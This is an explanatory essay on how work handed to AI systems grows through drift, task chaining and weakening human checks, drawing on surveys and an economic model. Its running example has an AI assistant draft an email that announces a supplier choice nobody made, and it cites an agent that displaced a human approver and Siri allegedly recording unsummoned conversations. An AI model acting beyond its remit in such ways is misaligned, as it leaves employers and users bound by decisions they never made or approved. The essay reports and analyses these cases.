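# How Organisations Hand Over Unwanted Work to AI, and How the Handover Grows

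## What it means to hand a task to AI

Delegating a task to AI means having an AI system do all or part of it on a person's behalf. People have handed work to machines for centuries, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write, summarise and weigh options, tasks that make up much of office work.

Ruth runs projects at a furniture importer and dislikes writing minutes. In March she lets an AI assistant write them from a recording, then reads the result and corrects the names. In May she also lets it write the follow-up emails telling each colleague what to do next, which she skims before sending. In September a meeting ends without a decision on which of two suppliers to use. The assistant drafts an email saying the firm will use the cheaper one. Ruth has forty other messages waiting and sends it, so the firm now has a supplier that nobody there chose.

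A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a set of minutes. A job is a bundle of tasks, and people rarely feel the same about all of them. For *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers to rate individual tasks from their own occupations. One nurse rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful, but recording patients' medical information and vital signs as less meaningful.

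Automation is when AI does a task with little or no human involvement, and augmentation is when a person does the task with AI's help. The two words fit tasks better than jobs. Ruth's AI assistant had more or less automated her meeting minutes by the spring, but anyone looking at her whole job would have said that it augmented her.

In March the assistant only produced text. If it could also open her mail program, send the emails and book the next meeting, it would be an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person telling it each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's agency from its autonomy. Agency is the capacity to act, which depends on the tools an agent has. Autonomy is the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without user involvement. An agent that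 can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The paper concludes that autonomy is a deliberate design decision, so a developer can build a very capable agent that still has to consult its user.

### A ladder of delegation

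Engineers have long ranked how people and machines can share work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and follows it through the car industry's levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues define five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A simpler scale is enough for office work.

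| Rung | Ruth's emails | What Ruth still does | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggests | It offers phrases while she types | Writes the email | Operator |
| AI drafts and a person edits | It writes the whole email | Reads, corrects, sends | Collaborator |
| AI acts after approval | It has the email ready and asks | Says yes or no | Approver |
| AI acts and a person watches | It sends, and she can see what it sent | Steps in if something looks wrong | Observer |
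| AI acts alone | It sends | Nothing | None |

The levels match only loosely. In Feng's consultant role, the agent leads the work and asks the person for expertise and preferences, which falls somewhere between editing and approving. Feng's observer can always monitor the agent, so the scheme has no level at which the person is completely absent.

Whether a person is absent, though, often depends on what that person does. If Ruth's assistant sends her emails by itself, it is supervised in a week when she checks the sent folder and unsupervised in a week when she does not, even with the same software and settings. Approval has this weakness too, and Feng and colleagues list preventing "meaningless approvals" among the problems that designers have yet to solve. A developer can choose how often an agent must ask, as they rightly say, but not how carefully anyone reads the question. Most agents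 are not fully autonomous, according to the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), so a good deal of real delegation happens at levels of autonomy where a person still has something to do and may or may not be doing it.

This is why sign-off and checking need separate names. Sign-off is a person's formal approval of work or an action, which makes that person answerable for it. Checking is examining AI output closely enough to find its errors. Ruth signed off on the supplier email without checking it (economists would say she had formal but not real authority). People are more likely to check something if they will have to answer for it. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the researcher Emma Wiles says she would probably read a ChatGPT draft of an email before sending it, because her name is at the bottom. But managers who receive work from what their firm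 calls an "AI employee" tend to assume the firm would not have given them a bad one, and they check the work less closely.

The rungs also differ in how easily a mistake can be found and undone. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation as involving the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, as well as the division of work. They advise anyone who delegates to consider, among other things, whether the effects can be undone and how hard the result is to verify. They give drafting an email as an example of a reversible task and sending one to an outsider as an example of an irreversible one. Ruth can quickly check meeting minutes against the recording and correct them the next day. She has no recording to check a choice of supplier against, and the choice is awkward to take back once the losing firm has received its rejection.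 Her assistant moved from tasks that are easy to check and reverse to one that is hard to check and hard to reverse, and her screen looked much the same each time.

### Why a task is unwanted

Ruth gave up the minutes first because she found them dull. Roboticists have long justified their machines by pointing to "dull, dirty and dangerous" work, but in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 919 robotics publications that used the phrase and found that only 25 defined any part of it. Drawing on the social sciences, they define dull work as repetitive and lacking in autonomy, and they add that outsiders are bad at spotting it. Walking miles to gather firewood looks like drudgery, but some of the Indian women in one ethnography valued the walk for company and mutual support. The worker has to judge whether a task is dull. Someone else at Ruth's firm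 may like writing the minutes, because whoever writes them has some say in what the meeting decided.

A task can be dull without being pointless. Checking a long column of doses, for example, may be tedious but matter a great deal. The idea of pointless work comes from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which Ghia and colleagues applied to single tasks rather than whole jobs. They asked workers how far they agreed with five statements: that the task feels pointless, that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, that it does not contribute to the organisation's goals, that they would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside their field, and that they do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances.

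The higher a task scored, the more its owner wanted AI to do it and the less human involvement the owner thought it needed. Owners may be wrong about how much involvement a task needs because, as Ghia and colleagues point out, a task that feels disconnected from any result may still serve compliance or accountability. The nurse's record of vital signs is probably an example, since the next person to treat the patient will rely on it. Someone who finds a task pointless probably wants to be rid of it, but that feeling is weak evidence about how much harm an error in the task could do.

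The remaining reason to hand over a task is that it is morally uncomfortable. The sociology of this goes back to Everett Hughes, an American teaching in Frankfurt, who visited the home of a German architect in 1948. The architect said he was ashamed of the Nazi atrocities, but then said there had been a Jewish "problem" that somebody had to settle. *How our lives depend on dirty work* (McBain, 2021) reports that this conversation inspired Hughes's later writing on dirty work, meaning work that respectable people regard as wrong, would not do themselves, and tacitly allow others to do for them. Nakajima and colleagues describe the mechanism as moral outsourcing. The public benefits, the people who do the work bear the moral stain, and distance lets everyone else feel uninvolved.

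*The Social Drama of Daily Work* (Schneewind, 2024) sets out a more everyday sense that Hughes also gave the term. Every occupation has tasks that its members feel are beneath them, and outsiders cannot guess which. Surgeons do not mind blood while they operate, but they would be deeply offended if asked to mop it off the floor. Teachers hate grading partly because it brings out a power over students that they would prefer to forget. Doctors see themselves as healers and find it demeaning to discuss fees, so they leave that to receptionists and financial administrators. People pass such work down the hierarchy or to another occupation, often under a softer name. Those who receive it develop an occupation of their own, with its own pride, and in time they look for someone else to take the worst of it.

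Much of this is about status rather than conscience. Grading involves both, and so would an email turning down a supplier Ruth has known for years, the kind of message a person might be glad not to write.

Organisations can now send dirty work to AI, which, unlike an orderly or a receptionist, cannot object. Schneewind recounts that managers at an American pickle factory at the start of the twentieth century told a man to scrub the floor on his hands and knees. He asked for his pay and said that he was going home. The men there cleaned with a hose and brooms, while the women, who resented the job just as much, went on kneeling. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference", from the study of organisations, for the instructions that a subordinate will carry out without moral scrutiny. They write that safety training and system instructions set the edges of this zone in present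 AI systems, and that a model complies with any request that does not trip a firm prohibition. A model may well carry out a request that is shabby but not prohibited.

Humans face a temptation too. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes people who run AI systems escaping guilt and regret by placing the moral burden on a program that has no conscience, and says that handing morally weighty decisions to such a machine "seems like cheating". Automating a nasty job is sometimes an improvement, because nobody has to do it any more. In other cases people still do the job out of sight, as Nakajima and colleagues say of the content moderators and data labellers whose labour keeps automated services running.

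### Two meanings of "would not sign off on"

People often say that the person responsible for a piece of AI work would never have signed off on it. They can mean that the person would have refused to delegate the task if asked beforehand. For example, Ruth would have said no if someone had asked her in March whether the assistant could choose the firm's suppliers. They can also mean that the person would have rejected the result after reading it properly. If Ruth had read the September email carefully, she would have seen that it announced a decision the meeting never made.

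In her case both are true, but one can be true without the other. If the cheaper supplier was the right choice, Ruth could have no complaint about the result and still object strongly to how it came about. The reverse happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York court case that The Decision Lab's *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?* retells. Lawyers willingly used ChatGPT to help with a brief. It supplied citations to cases that did not exist, the lawyers filed them without looking them up in the usual legal databases, and the judge fined them. They would have rejected the result if they had checked it.

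Bad results and unwanted delegations need different remedies. Careful reading catches bad results, but if the output looks fine, it won't reveal that the task should never have been delegated. Asking beforehand catches the unwanted delegation but does nothing about an invented citation. People can also easily overrate their power to reject a result. In a survey of 1,000 US managers reported by HR Dive, 91% said they would override an AI layoff recommendation they disagreed with, but 43% said they at least occasionally let AI make layoff decisions unsupervised, which leaves them little chance to disagree.

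Whether the employer approves is also a separate matter. Unsanctioned use is AI use at work that the employer or institution has not approved or has forbidden. Even if Ruth's firm bought the assistant and trained her on it, her use of it still ended in a supplier that no one chose.

### Drift and good sense

Delegation drift is when people come to delegate more, or check less, through many small steps and no single decision. The Decision Lab calls much the same thing "delegation creep". People usually start with low-stakes help and check it line by line, then find it good, check less, and ask for more. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, use "delegation drift" in a related sense, for people who consult AI earlier and earlier until they turn to it before doing any thinking of their own.

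Drift can happen through inaction. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways agents fail their users, describes permissions that stay in force after the conditions behind them have changed, because no one renews them, narrows them or hands them back to the user. Its example is Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Users had allowed it to respond to the words "Hey Siri", but plaintiffs alleged that it also captured conversations when nobody had summoned it, and that the data went to advertisers. Apple paid $95 million to settle, without admitting liability.

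A good rival reading is that people hand over more because they notice the systems improving. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls it rational, and empirically common, to trust and use an AI more when one judges it to be more accurate. By September Ruth had seen six months of accurate minutes, and continuing to check names that were already correct would have wasted her morning. It is also not suspicious that she never held a meeting about it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) observes that delegation is rarely a single decision, and that people may keep overseeing even a system they trust when the task feels consequential. On this view, people adjust sensibly as they go, which is why the handover grows in small steps.

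After six months of good minutes, Ruth has good reason to think the assistant writes good minutes, but almost none to think it can choose a supplier, or even notice that a meeting failed to choose one. Reconsidering the handover sensibly also requires someone who can still judge the work. Kuhn and colleagues think it is generally harmless to hand over routine, peripheral work, but harmful to hand over the thinking through which a person learns. Past some point the result is deskilling, the loss of a worker's ability to do or judge a task because AI now does it. A deskilled worker will keep feeling that the system deserves her trust, whether or not it does.

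Two questions separate drift from deliberate choice. Did anyone decide? And did checking keep pace with the stakes?

A decision counts only if someone with the authority to make it considered this task, at this rung of the ladder, and said yes. It need not be formal. Ruth's decision about the minutes counted, though she made it alone at her desk in March. A signature may not be enough. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent that took over an engineer's place in an approval process. The rule required a second person, and one was still named on paper, but that person no longer made the decision.

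Tomašev and colleagues argue that the right amount of oversight depends on the task, so checking can keep pace with the work even if someone reads the minutes less closely after months of good ones. *Following Delegation Traces* suggests that someone who delegates broadly and recovers quickly from errors may be overseeing the work better than someone who delegates very little and inspects none of it. The pattern to look for is the one in Ruth's case, where checking fell while the stakes rose.

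The two answers do not always agree. Sometimes checking keeps up even though nobody decided anything, and then the growth is untidy but probably harmless. It is worse when people make a decision and then don't check the results. If the directors of Ruth's firm had voted to let software choose their suppliers and then never looked at its choices, the problem would be their decision, and calling it drift would excuse them.

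## Which tasks workers say they want automated

Judging whether a handover has gone further than people intended requires knowing what they intended. In the first half of 2025, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about which of their tasks they wanted automated. The survey covered 844 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does. Workers can do all of these tasks on a computer, and do them at least monthly. Fifty-two AI researchers and engineers rated AI's ability to do the same tasks. The resulting database is called WORKBank.

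Workers first described their jobs aloud, then rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, they said how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do the task, and how much they enjoyed it, leaving pay aside. For the main question, they imagined an AI system that could do the task completely and answered "how much do you want it to do it for you?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). So a worker who answered "a lot" was agreeing to hand the task to a competent system, and may not want to hand over as much to the software they use now.

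The average answer was above 3 on 46.1% of the tasks, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. Strong feelings were rarer, with the average reaching 4 on 7.1% of tasks and falling to 2 or lower on 6.2%.

Most of the tasks that workers most wanted automated involve records, scheduling or backups. Tax preparers gave the top score of 5 to scheduling appointments with clients, and payroll clerks gave 4.6 to correcting earlier pay errors. Editors gave only 1.6 to writing articles. Some chores that an outsider might expect workers to want automated also scored low, such as tracing lost luggage (1.5, from ticket agents) and cataloguing library books (1.67). Logistics analysts gave 1.5 to contacting potential vendors, which is close to the work that Ruth's assistant strayed into when it picked a supplier.

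These averages come from few people, at most about eight ratings per task, and the people disagreed. After Shao and her co-authors accounted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, the task being rated explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in the ratings. They take this as confirmation that the tasks themselves matter, and it probably is. It also means that two people in the same occupation can easily feel differently about the same task, as Ruth and a colleague might about the minutes, so a manager who automated a task because "the workers want it gone" could be overruling many of them.

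Workers who rated a task 3 or more chose their reasons from a list. They chose freeing up time for higher-value work in 69.4% of cases, repetitiveness and better quality in 46.6% each, and stress in 25.5%. They were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation they thought might lead to losing their job, though both correlations are weak (about −0.28 and −0.22).

The researchers used a language model to sort workers' spoken answers to an open question about using AI at work. Some 28% of workers voiced a fear or another negative feeling. Within that group, 45% doubted AI's accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16.3% said it lacked human qualities. About one worker in eight therefore raised doubts about accuracy, but Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary from the university's AI institute, leaves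 out the 28% and reports the figure as 45%. Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where workers were positive about automating only 17.1% of tasks. One of them wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but ruled out using it for "content creation".

### Tasks that AI can do and workers want to keep

Shao and colleagues combined what workers wanted with what the experts thought AI could do, which gave them four zones.

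| | Experts: AI can do it | Experts: AI cannot do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want it automated** | Green Light Zone | R&D Opportunity Zone |
| **Workers do not** | Red Light Zone | Low Priority Zone |

They advise caution in the Red Light Zone, where AI can do the tasks well but workers would rather do them themselves, because workers may resist and the wider social effects may be bad. It is also the zone where delegation can most easily spread further than people intended. When AI does a task badly, the poor results will often keep the task in human hands. In the Red Light Zone, the only obstacle is the worker's preference, which is a weak one when the worker is tired or when a manager sets up the software.

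Workers' wishes correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings of what AI can do (0.17), so workers were not simply asking for whatever AI already did well. The experts' ratings date from early 2025, and tasks change zone as AI improves. A task that workers don't want automated can move from the Low Priority Zone to the Red Light Zone even if no worker changes their mind.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how fast AI is improving. Its 130 test tasks are based on work that WORKBank respondents wanted to delegate, and an agent gets credit for a chain of reasoning only if every step is right. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks, and the older Claude Opus 4, running in the same software, scored 21.9%. Stronger models have come out since. There is no obvious reason why AI should improve only at tasks that workers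 want to hand over, so the Red Light Zone is probably bigger now than when the experts drew it.

AI may take over work that people enjoy, and not only the drudgery they hope to hand over. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used patents to estimate which tasks AI is likely to affect, and compared them with workers' feelings about the same tasks. Workers associated the tasks that AI is likely to affect with more happiness and more freedom to decide how to do them. The tasks that AI is less likely to affect called for emotional awareness and contact in person. These results need care because the main analysis used a language model to extend the ratings of 202 workers to about 10,000 tasks. In the human ratings alone, six of the seven differences held, and the exception was that the affected tasks need more creativity. Patents also reflect what inventors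 are aiming at, which may not be what employers have installed.

Investors do not seem to have taken much notice of workers' wishes either. Shao and colleagues listed the AI companies backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, and had a language model match each one to the WORKBank tasks its product was meant for. Of these matches, 41.0% fell in the Low Priority or Red Light zones. The researchers reasonably call this a mismatch, but the matches were spread fairly evenly over all four zones, so investors seem indifferent to what workers want rather than intent on automating the tasks they want to keep. The 41% is a share of matches, not of tasks as Stanford HAI reports. Stanford HAI also treats it as evidence of how companies use AI, though some of the products may have had very few customers.

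### How much human involvement a task needs

Shao and colleagues also wanted to know how much of a task people would keep. They asked workers to suppose that an AI system was assisting, and to say "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" for a good result. The answers run along what they call the Human Agency Scale:

- H1: the AI does the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the AI needs a little human input to do its best.
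- H3: human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to finish the task.
- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

A high level is no better than a low one. The scale measures how much a task needs from a person, whereas the ladder of delegation ranks the ways someone can set up a system, so a task's level may not match how it is delegated. Ruth's follow-up emails were arguably an H3 task, because she knew what the meeting had decided and the assistant did not, but by September she was giving them only the attention an H2 task needs.

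The wording leaves some doubt about what the answers mean. Workers judged how much collaboration a task would *need*, but Shao and her co-authors read the answers as the level workers *desire*. Someone who picks H4 may enjoy the work, or may expect the AI to get it wrong. As AI improves, workers who expect errors should change their minds, but those who enjoy the work have no particular reason to.

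H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts picked the same level for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and less on 25.6%. Where workers wanted more, the gap was two levels on 16.4% of all tasks, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*.

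| Occupation | Workers' most common level | Experts' most common level |
|---|---|---|
| Financial examiners | H4 | H1 |
| Lawyers | H3 | H2 |
| Travel agents | H2 | H1 |
| Public relations specialists | H3 | H4 |
| Transportation planners | H3 | H4 |
| Aerospace engineers | H3 | H5 |

Shao and her co-authors mainly worry about friction with workers who want to hold on to their work. The quarter at the other end is more troubling for anyone concerned about errors, because workers there may be less involved than the technology requires.

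The experts' ratings may be wrong, though, because the experts know AI but mostly do not know the jobs. They also agreed with one another only moderately (0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A financial examiner, who checks whether banks are obeying the law, may think the work needs a lot of human involvement because they know something about banks that a machine-learning researcher does not.

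### Tasks that feel pointless

Workers may be most likely to step back too far from tasks they see as pointless. Ghia and colleagues collected 620 ratings of 171 tasks from their 202 workers. When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures the usual spread), workers' desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale, and the human involvement they thought it needed was 0.22 points lower. These are moderate effects, and each worker gave all their ratings in one survey, so a worker's bad mood about a task could have affected both answers.

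For the tasks that felt most pointless, workers preferred an AI that was fast, simple, decisive and inclined to follow rules. They cared less about extreme precision and whether the AI could explain itself, though they still wanted it to be polite. The researchers conclude that workers mostly want such a task "out of the way".

The high-scoring tasks include some whose importance workers may underestimate, such as processing loan applications and preparing, drafting and reviewing legal documents. A clerk may see little importance in the hundredth loan application of the month, but it probably matters to the applicant. Compliance work is especially easy to misjudge in this way. A record kept in case of an audit or a lawsuit has no visible effect on an ordinary day, so the person who keeps it may go for years without seeing a reason to think it useful. When the audit comes, the record needs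 to be precise and someone needs to be able to explain how it was produced, but these are the qualities workers were most willing to do without.

The tasks workers most wanted automated in WORKBank include some of the same sort. Emergency dispatchers rated maintaining staff rosters and call-out files at 4.67, and court clerks rated telling people when to appear in court at 4.33. Both tasks are dull, and a mistake in either could do serious harm.

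There is still a reasonable case for automating these tasks. They follow rules, bored clerks make mistakes too, and Ghia and colleagues argue that if AI does such tasks reliably, the organisation keeps the safeguard and the worker gets time for something better. They suggest giving AI more autonomy on tasks that score as pointless, and treating frequent human overrides as a sign that something is wrong. But people override the AI only when they check its work. If workers have stopped checking, as their answers suggest they would like to, overrides will stay near zero whether the system is good or bad. Someone would have to check a sample of the output regularly, preferably someone who does not find the task pointless.

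### Keeping the last word

Many people say they would let AI do a task but make the decision themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had already used AI. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. People wanted AI to do most in travel and communication (averages of 2.40 and 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4) and least in mental health (1.51). Work, which included hiring, expense claims and letters about pay, was towards the lower end, at 1.96. In 11.1% of the answers about work, people wanted AI to do the entire task.

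Wheeler and her co-authors then asked people who wanted at least some AI involvement how the AI should go about it. One wanted it to handle changes to health routines "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another was happy for an agent to find appointment times if it would "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers call this bounded autonomy. In the ratings, too, how much people wanted AI to do was unrelated to how much collaboration they thought necessary, after controlling for trust and other factors. People who wanted to hand over most of a task could still want to be involved in it.

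But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a human. This is a minimum, because respondents weren't asked about authority and some surely took their own veto for granted. WORKBank respondents, who chose from a list of levels of involvement, often picked partnership, so people seem to claim a say more readily when a questionnaire offers them one. The software that an office buys may not offer one. The person who wanted to review "major changes" would also depend on the agent to recognise which changes were major, and Ruth's assistant did not flag choosing a supplier as unusual.

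### Why these surveys cannot show drift

These are all stated preferences. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, a 2025 study of live decision-making, warns that stated preferences about delegation may not match the choices people make during a task. There is a hint of this mismatch in WORKBank. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude at about the same time, though some of these occupations may simply employ few people. Shao and colleagues also accept that some workers may have given guarded answers because they feared surveillance or losing their jobs. Other evidence is needed to show what software engineers actually delegate and how many people use AI at work.

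Each survey also recorded people's preferences at a single time, so none can show drift on its own. Comparing surveys from different years proves very little if they put different questions to different people about different tasks. For example, *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) asked people about 100 tasks, on a scale from "human only" to "AI only", and on average people did not prefer full automation for any of them. Six years later, in a survey that differed in all three ways, tax preparers gave appointment scheduling the highest score available. *Understanding Role Switching* also mentions studies that followed people over time and found them more willing to delegate as AI got better. That finding is consistent with drift, but also with people sensibly noticing that the systems had improved.

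The closest these surveys come to evidence of drift is that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. Wheeler and colleagues found a difference of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, after controlling for trust, attitudes to AI and many other factors. One explanation is that using AI makes people more willing to hand work to it. Someone who sees an AI succeed will tend to believe in it more, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that people who believe in an AI's accuracy delegate more to it. But because Wheeler and colleagues controlled for trust, the 0.16 should largely exclude any willingness that grew out of trust.

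The remaining difference could come from habit. It could equally arise because people who disliked a task took it to AI early, and would have wanted more automation whether or not they had tried it. The comparison is also a little rough, because the researchers counted people who had never done the task among those who had not used AI for it. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to survey the same workers before and after they got the software, and ideally choose at random who got it first.

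## Why automating one task pulls in the tasks next to it

The surveys asked people about one task at a time, but tasks at work come in sequences, and a task's neighbours can affect who does it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues model this effect economically in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (February 2026, revised October 2026). In their model, a firm can save money by giving AI a task that a person would do more cheaply, if AI also does a task next to it.

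One of their examples is a data scientist who chooses a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. Suppose she always has AI draft the report. She can analyse the data herself first, or have AI do both the analysis and the report. Either way she reads one report. If reading it takes equally long, handing over the analysis saves her all the time she used to spend on it, and the only drawback is that the AI is more likely to get something wrong.

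### One check for the whole chain

Demirer and colleagues call the pieces of work steps. A step is about the size of an ordinary task, and a firm can get it done in three ways:

- A person does the step by hand, which takes a known amount of time, the manual time.
- AI does the step and a person checks the result. Prompting the AI and checking one attempt takes a time *t*, and each attempt is right with probability *q*. If the attempt is wrong, the person tries again. A right answer takes 1/*q* attempts on average, so the expected time is *t*/*q*.
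- AI does the step as part of a chain of consecutive steps, and a person checks only what comes out of the last one. If the result is wrong, the AI runs the whole chain again.

A chain succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of its steps' *q*s. Its expected time is the last step's *t* divided by that product. The AI's running time is free, as if the firm had already paid for a subscription.

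In the model, a lone AI step is always checked, and AI can work unsupervised only inside a chain. In the paper's words, the earlier steps of the chain run "entirely beneath" the awareness of the worker responsible for the result.

This makes checking a fixed cost, meaning one that stays the same however much you produce. The check takes as long after ten steps as after two. Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but requires no extra checking. If a person does that step instead, the chain has to stop there, and somebody must either check the AI's work up to that point or do that work by hand.

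### A worked example

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps and invented numbers. The steps could be reading hundreds of invoices, judging whether a supplier has been overcharging, and writing the supplier a letter. The first step is long, and AI nearly always gets it right, but checking the result takes as long as doing the step by hand. The second is quick for a person and hard for AI. The third suits AI well.

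| Step | Manual time | Checking time *t* | AI's chance of success *q* | Time with AI and a check (*t*/*q*) | Cheaper on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 | By hand |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 | By hand |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 | AI |

A manager who judged each step separately would leave the first two with a person and give the third to AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three in a chain, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2565, so the AI fails about three times for every success. But each attempt takes only 4 units of the worker's time, so the total is 4 / 0.2565 = 15.6.

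| Arrangement | Total time |
|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 by hand, AI does step 3 | 35.4 |
| Step 1 by hand, AI chains steps 2 and 3 | 39.8 |
| AI chains steps 1 and 2, then does step 3 with its own check | 16.7 |
| AI chains all three | 15.6 |

Although a person does step 2 in about half the time, it goes to AI because it sits between step 1 and the end of the chain. Without step 1, a person would do step 2, because chaining steps 2 and 3 takes 4 / (0.3 × 0.9) = 14.8, whereas doing step 2 by hand and giving step 3 to AI takes 10.4. But when step 1 is included and a person does step 2, someone has to check step 1, and that check is so slow that a person may as well do step 1 too.

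Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from no longer checking the first step's output. The AI is still right 95% of the time, and the firm had been paying to catch the errors in the other 5%.

The table also shows that adding a second check, after step 2, raises the total cost only from 15.6 to 16.7. A cautious firm might accept that increase, but the firm in the model minimises cost, so it drops the check.

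### Small steps and jumps

Someone who handed over one step at a time would never reach the three-step chain. If AI already does step 3, adding only step 2 or only step 1 makes things worse. Adding both together is the only way to gain from the chain. This probably happens when someone buys software that covers the whole sequence, or asks an agent for the finished letter rather than for help with the wording. That person decides to hand over the letter, and the judgement about overcharging goes to AI as part of it.

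If AI were a bit better at step 2, succeeding half the time, small changes would be enough to leave the worker with only the letter to read. Using a person for step 2 alone would still take less (6 against 7), but chaining steps 2 and 3 would take 8.9 instead of 10.4. Adding step 1 to that chain would then take almost nothing extra and save 25. Each change would look sensible at the time. This is closer to delegation drift, although everyone involved may be making good decisions. Software for doctors' notes also spread along a workflow, later taking on orders and billing.

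The order of the steps matters as well. Demirer and colleagues take two steps that suit AI fairly well (manual time 8, checking time 6, *q* of 0.7) and two that do not. Alone, an easy step takes 8.6 with AI, so a person should do it. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI at all. If the two easy steps are side by side, AI can chain them in 12.2 instead of the 16 they take by hand, and half of the work goes to AI. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham reports the researchers' comparison of teachers and tutors. Much of their work is similar, but a teacher prepares material in advance, which AI can do in one run, whereas a tutor goes back and forth with the student.

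Improvement in AI also has uneven effects. In a two-step version of the example, the firm uses no AI until AI's general quality reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then gives AI the easy step, and further improvement only makes that step a little cheaper until quality reaches about 0.92. The firm then suddenly chains both steps, even though AI still fails at the hard one nearly six times in ten.

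Demirer and colleagues prove that, if the times stay the same, making AI more reliable at a step or its neighbours can move that step from a person to AI but never back. The proof covers only a step and its two neighbours, with the rest of the workflow held fixed. The firm in the model knows every *q* and chooses the cheapest arrangement, so it delegates more because it keeps reconsidering and finding that more delegation is cheaper, not because it drifts.

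### When the checker misses something

All this depends on the model's assumptions that checking the final output takes the same time however much of the work AI did, and that the check reveals every failure. In practice, a worker who reads a letter accusing a supplier of overcharging cannot tell whether the AI misread an invoice unless she opens the invoices. The check takes longer if she does, and she will miss errors if she trusts the letter instead.

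On the first possibility, Demirer and colleagues point out that even if longer chains took longer to check, chaining would still save time as long as the extra checking took less time than doing the added step separately. In the example, the check at the end could take 9 units instead of 4, and the full chain would still take less time than leaving steps 1 and 2 to a person.

They do not consider the second. Burnham writes in an article for managers that handing over a whole sequence can be worthwhile even if the quality of individual steps is slightly lower. The model does not allow for this loss of quality, because in it nobody accepts a wrong result. When the AI does bad work, it has to try again, which only takes more time.

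The following calculation extends the model and does not come from the paper. Suppose the checker catches nine failures in ten. The three-step chain is right 25.65% of the time, and a tenth of the 74.35% of results that are wrong pass the check. The worker therefore accepts 25.65% + 7.4% = 33.1% of attempts, and the expected time falls to 4 / 0.331 = 12.1. About 22% of the results she accepts (7.4 / 33.1) are faulty.

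| Arrangement | Time if the checker catches everything | Time if the checker misses one failure in ten | Accepted results that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 by hand, AI does step 3 | 35.4 | 35.4 | About 1% |
| AI chains all three | 15.6 | 12.1 | About 22% |

When AI does only the last step, the same checker with the same miss rate lets through about 1% faulty results. That figure is somewhat too low because the model also leaves out mistakes people make by hand. The gap is still large because the long chain fails about three times for every success, and each failure is another chance for the checker to miss a bad result.

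Missed errors also make the chain look more efficient. The manager sees that the work now takes 12.1 units of time instead of 15.6, but cannot tell from that figure that the time fell because the worker accepted letters she should have sent back.

With a worse checker, the effect spreads to other steps. If she misses one failure in six, chaining just steps 2 and 3 appears to take 10.2, less than the 10.4 with step 2 done by hand. Step 2 would then go to AI even without step 1 beside it, and about 31% of the accepted results would be faulty. The handover grew here because checking got worse, even though AI had not improved. It would be sensible for people to check less because the work had got better.

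The first of two good replies is that the firm may still be right to use the chain. Even counting the time needed to fix faults later, the chain takes less time overall unless each faulty result takes more than about 109 units to fix, roughly three times as long as the whole job takes with a person on the first two steps. That seems unlikely for an internal memo but quite possible for a letter that starts a legal dispute. If the supplier spends that time, the firm may never count it.

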